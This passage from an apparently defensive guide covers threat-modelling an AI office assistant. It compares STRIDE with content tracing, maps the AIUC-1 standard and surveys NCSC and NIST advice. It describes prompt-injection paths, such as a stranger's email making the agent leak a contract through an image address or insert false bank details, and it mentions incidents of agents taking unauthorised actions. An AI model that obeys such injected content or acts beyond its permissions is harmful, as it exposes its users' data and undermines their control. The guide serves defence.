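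A team may have to start with the component-by-component list because an auditor wants one by a fixed date. The team should still trace the flows through the whole system before anyone signs off the list, because a completed list makes a review look finished.

### Which approach finds what

The table below is a judgement, based on how the two methods work and on what each found in the office assistant.

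| Threat | A team listing threats by component | A team tracing content |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Finds the flaw by asking what each process could reveal | Usually misses it |
| Missing logs | Finds them by asking who could deny an action | Misses them |
| Overload | Finds it by asking what an attacker could exhaust | Misses it, because no data has to leak |
| A compromised package | Finds it only if the drawing or the threat list includes suppliers | Sees the possible damage, if it treats the package as a source |
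| Disclosure through legitimate tools | Tends to write one general entry for the agent | Finds each route |
| Unauthorised action | Sees that a stranger could borrow the user's authority | Sees which actions the stranger could cause, and from where |
| Misleading output | Finds it with OWASP's list, but STRIDE has no clear place for it | Sees that strangers can influence an answer, but not whether the answer is false |

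The team needs both methods to deal with a compromised package. It can use a list of suppliers to find out which packages the system contains. If it then assumes that a package inside the mail connector is hostile, it will see that the package can read the mailbox and contact an attacker's server. None of the three cuts would stop this, because the data never passes through the agent. The company would have to restrict which addresses the connector itself can reach.

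### What auditors and officials ask for

A customer or insurer may want evidence of an agent's security in a standard form. One option is certification under AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, which has about fifty requirements. An accredited auditor issues a certificate that lasts a year, with retests every quarter.

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (May 2026) maps the AIUC-1 standard to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. A team can look up a risk to find the relevant requirements, or a requirement to find the relevant risks. Schneider explains that each match is either primary, meaning the requirement directly mitigates the core of the risk, or secondary. Logging is primary for memory poisoning, which is hard to detect without records, but secondary for goal hijacking, because logs mostly help after the event.

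Schneider quotes the crosswalk's caveat that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". For example, the path in which a stranger's email makes the office assistant put a contract into the address of an image is goal hijacking. One of the primary requirements for goal hijacking is B006, on preventing unauthorised actions by the agent. The first piece of evidence for B006 is a configuration showing which services, interfaces and MCP servers the agent may reach. The company could produce an accurate configuration and still leak the contract, because the chat window, not the agent, requests the image.

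OWASP also identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements. Schneider compared them with the July 2026 release and found that it had filled some of the gaps. It now requires detailed logs of tool calls by default, for instance. Other additions, such as a control that detects changes to a tool's definition after approval, are "supplemental", so an auditor checks them only if the company opts in. The release still had nothing on kill switches, or on stopping an attacker from replaying old messages between agents.

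He therefore advises teams to start from attack paths and work towards the standard. A team that starts from the requirements could end up with certified agents that verify each other's identity but still accept a replayed message. The team should also write the attack path next to each control. Otherwise, a colleague who later edits the controls to match the standard may delete one that no requirement mentions. The standard changes every quarter, and one requirement cited in the crosswalk has already been retired, so the team needs to check its references against the current version.

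The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States give broader official guidance in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend fitting agents into an organisation's existing security model and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. On a strict reading, the office assistant falls short of this because it can open every file its user can.

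The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to threat-model an agent's prompts, tools, networks and accessible services, then use the results to choose further controls. They should not rely only on safeguards built into the model. For riskier deployments, the NCSC recommends sandboxes and, where possible, blocking all network connections except those the agent requires. It also recommends that every agent have its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

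The NCSC also expects organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately. Neither the trace nor the STRIDE questions would have prompted the office assistant's team to plan for this. The July release of AIUC-1 did not require a kill switch, so a certificate under it would not show that a company could stop its agent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has less to offer a team that needs instructions now. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a NIST project to adapt its main catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence". As of 20 October, the versions for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals, and the only outline available was for predictive AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST report, classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals,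 capabilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It should help teams describe threats consistently, but a taxonomy can't show which paths a particular system contains.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, offers advice on incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It may also apply to companies that deploy them.

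### Changes that reopen the model

A threat model describes the system on the day the team drew it. Five kinds of change should send the team back to it.

A new tool needs labels for trust, secrecy and outward reach. Suppose the office assistant gets access to the user's calendar and can send invitations without confirmation. Anyone can invite the user to a meeting, so the calendar is an untrusted entry. It is also a private store and an outward channel. The assistant now has three untrusted entries, three private stores and one outward channel that no control covers. This makes 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 open paths, where the design previously had none.

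**A new writer to a store** is probably the easiest change to miss, because nobody has to touch the agent. If a manager gave a supplier access to a shared folder, for example, the company files would become untrusted, but no arrow in the drawing would change. Whoever approves access to shared folders therefore needs to know that an agent reads them.

A changed tool description can turn a safe tool into a source of hostile instructions. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* uses "rug pull" for a silent change made to introduce malicious behaviour, and "drift alert" for a warning that a tool's definition no longer matches the stored version. Schneider suggests storing a cryptographic hash of the tool's description and schema at approval and comparing it at each call. But the hash will still match if the supplier, or someone who has broken into its server, changes what the tool does without changing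 its definition, so the team also needs to limit the tool's network access and credentials.

Switching to a new model doesn't change the attack paths, provided the team never counted the old model's good behaviour as a control. It can still change how often attacks succeed, because models differ greatly in their resistance to prompt injection. The team should therefore repeat its injection tests and check any safeguard that relies on a model, such as a classifier or a quarantined reader.

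An update that seems unrelated to the agent may add a new outward channel. If the chat window starts showing link previews, for example, it will request pages the user has not clicked on. In a system with two entries and two stores, that creates four new paths. An approved website can have the same effect if it starts forwarding requests.

The team should also review the threat model again after an incident, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed. The NCSC recommends regularly reassessing whether an agent's level of autonomy is still appropriate.

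### Six questions for a reviewer

Somebody who did not take part in the review can judge the finished model by asking these questions:

1. Does the drawing match the running system? The reviewer can take a day's tool calls from the log and look for an arrow for each one. They should also compare the tools in the agent's configuration with those in the drawing.
2. Who can write to each source? "It's internal" is a poor answer. A good one names the people and programs, and includes anyone whose text the agent may have saved to its memory.
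3. Which control cuts each dangerous path, and what happens if it fails? Schneider wants at least two independent controls for every high-priority step in an attack. Two filters that both miss the same disguised link do not count as independent.
4. Who can switch the controls off? For the office assistant, the reviewer would ask who can edit the list of approved sites, and whether anything besides the harness can use the mail connector's token.
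5. Has anyone tried the paths? The team can put a harmless marker in a test file, instruct the assistant to send it out through each channel, and see where it gets through. This tests the cuts even when the model would have resisted a real injection.
6. What did the team leave open, and who accepted the risk? In the office assistant, a stranger's email can still put false bank details into an answer. The model should name the person who accepted this and the changes that would make them reconsider, such as giving the assistant a tool that pays invoices.
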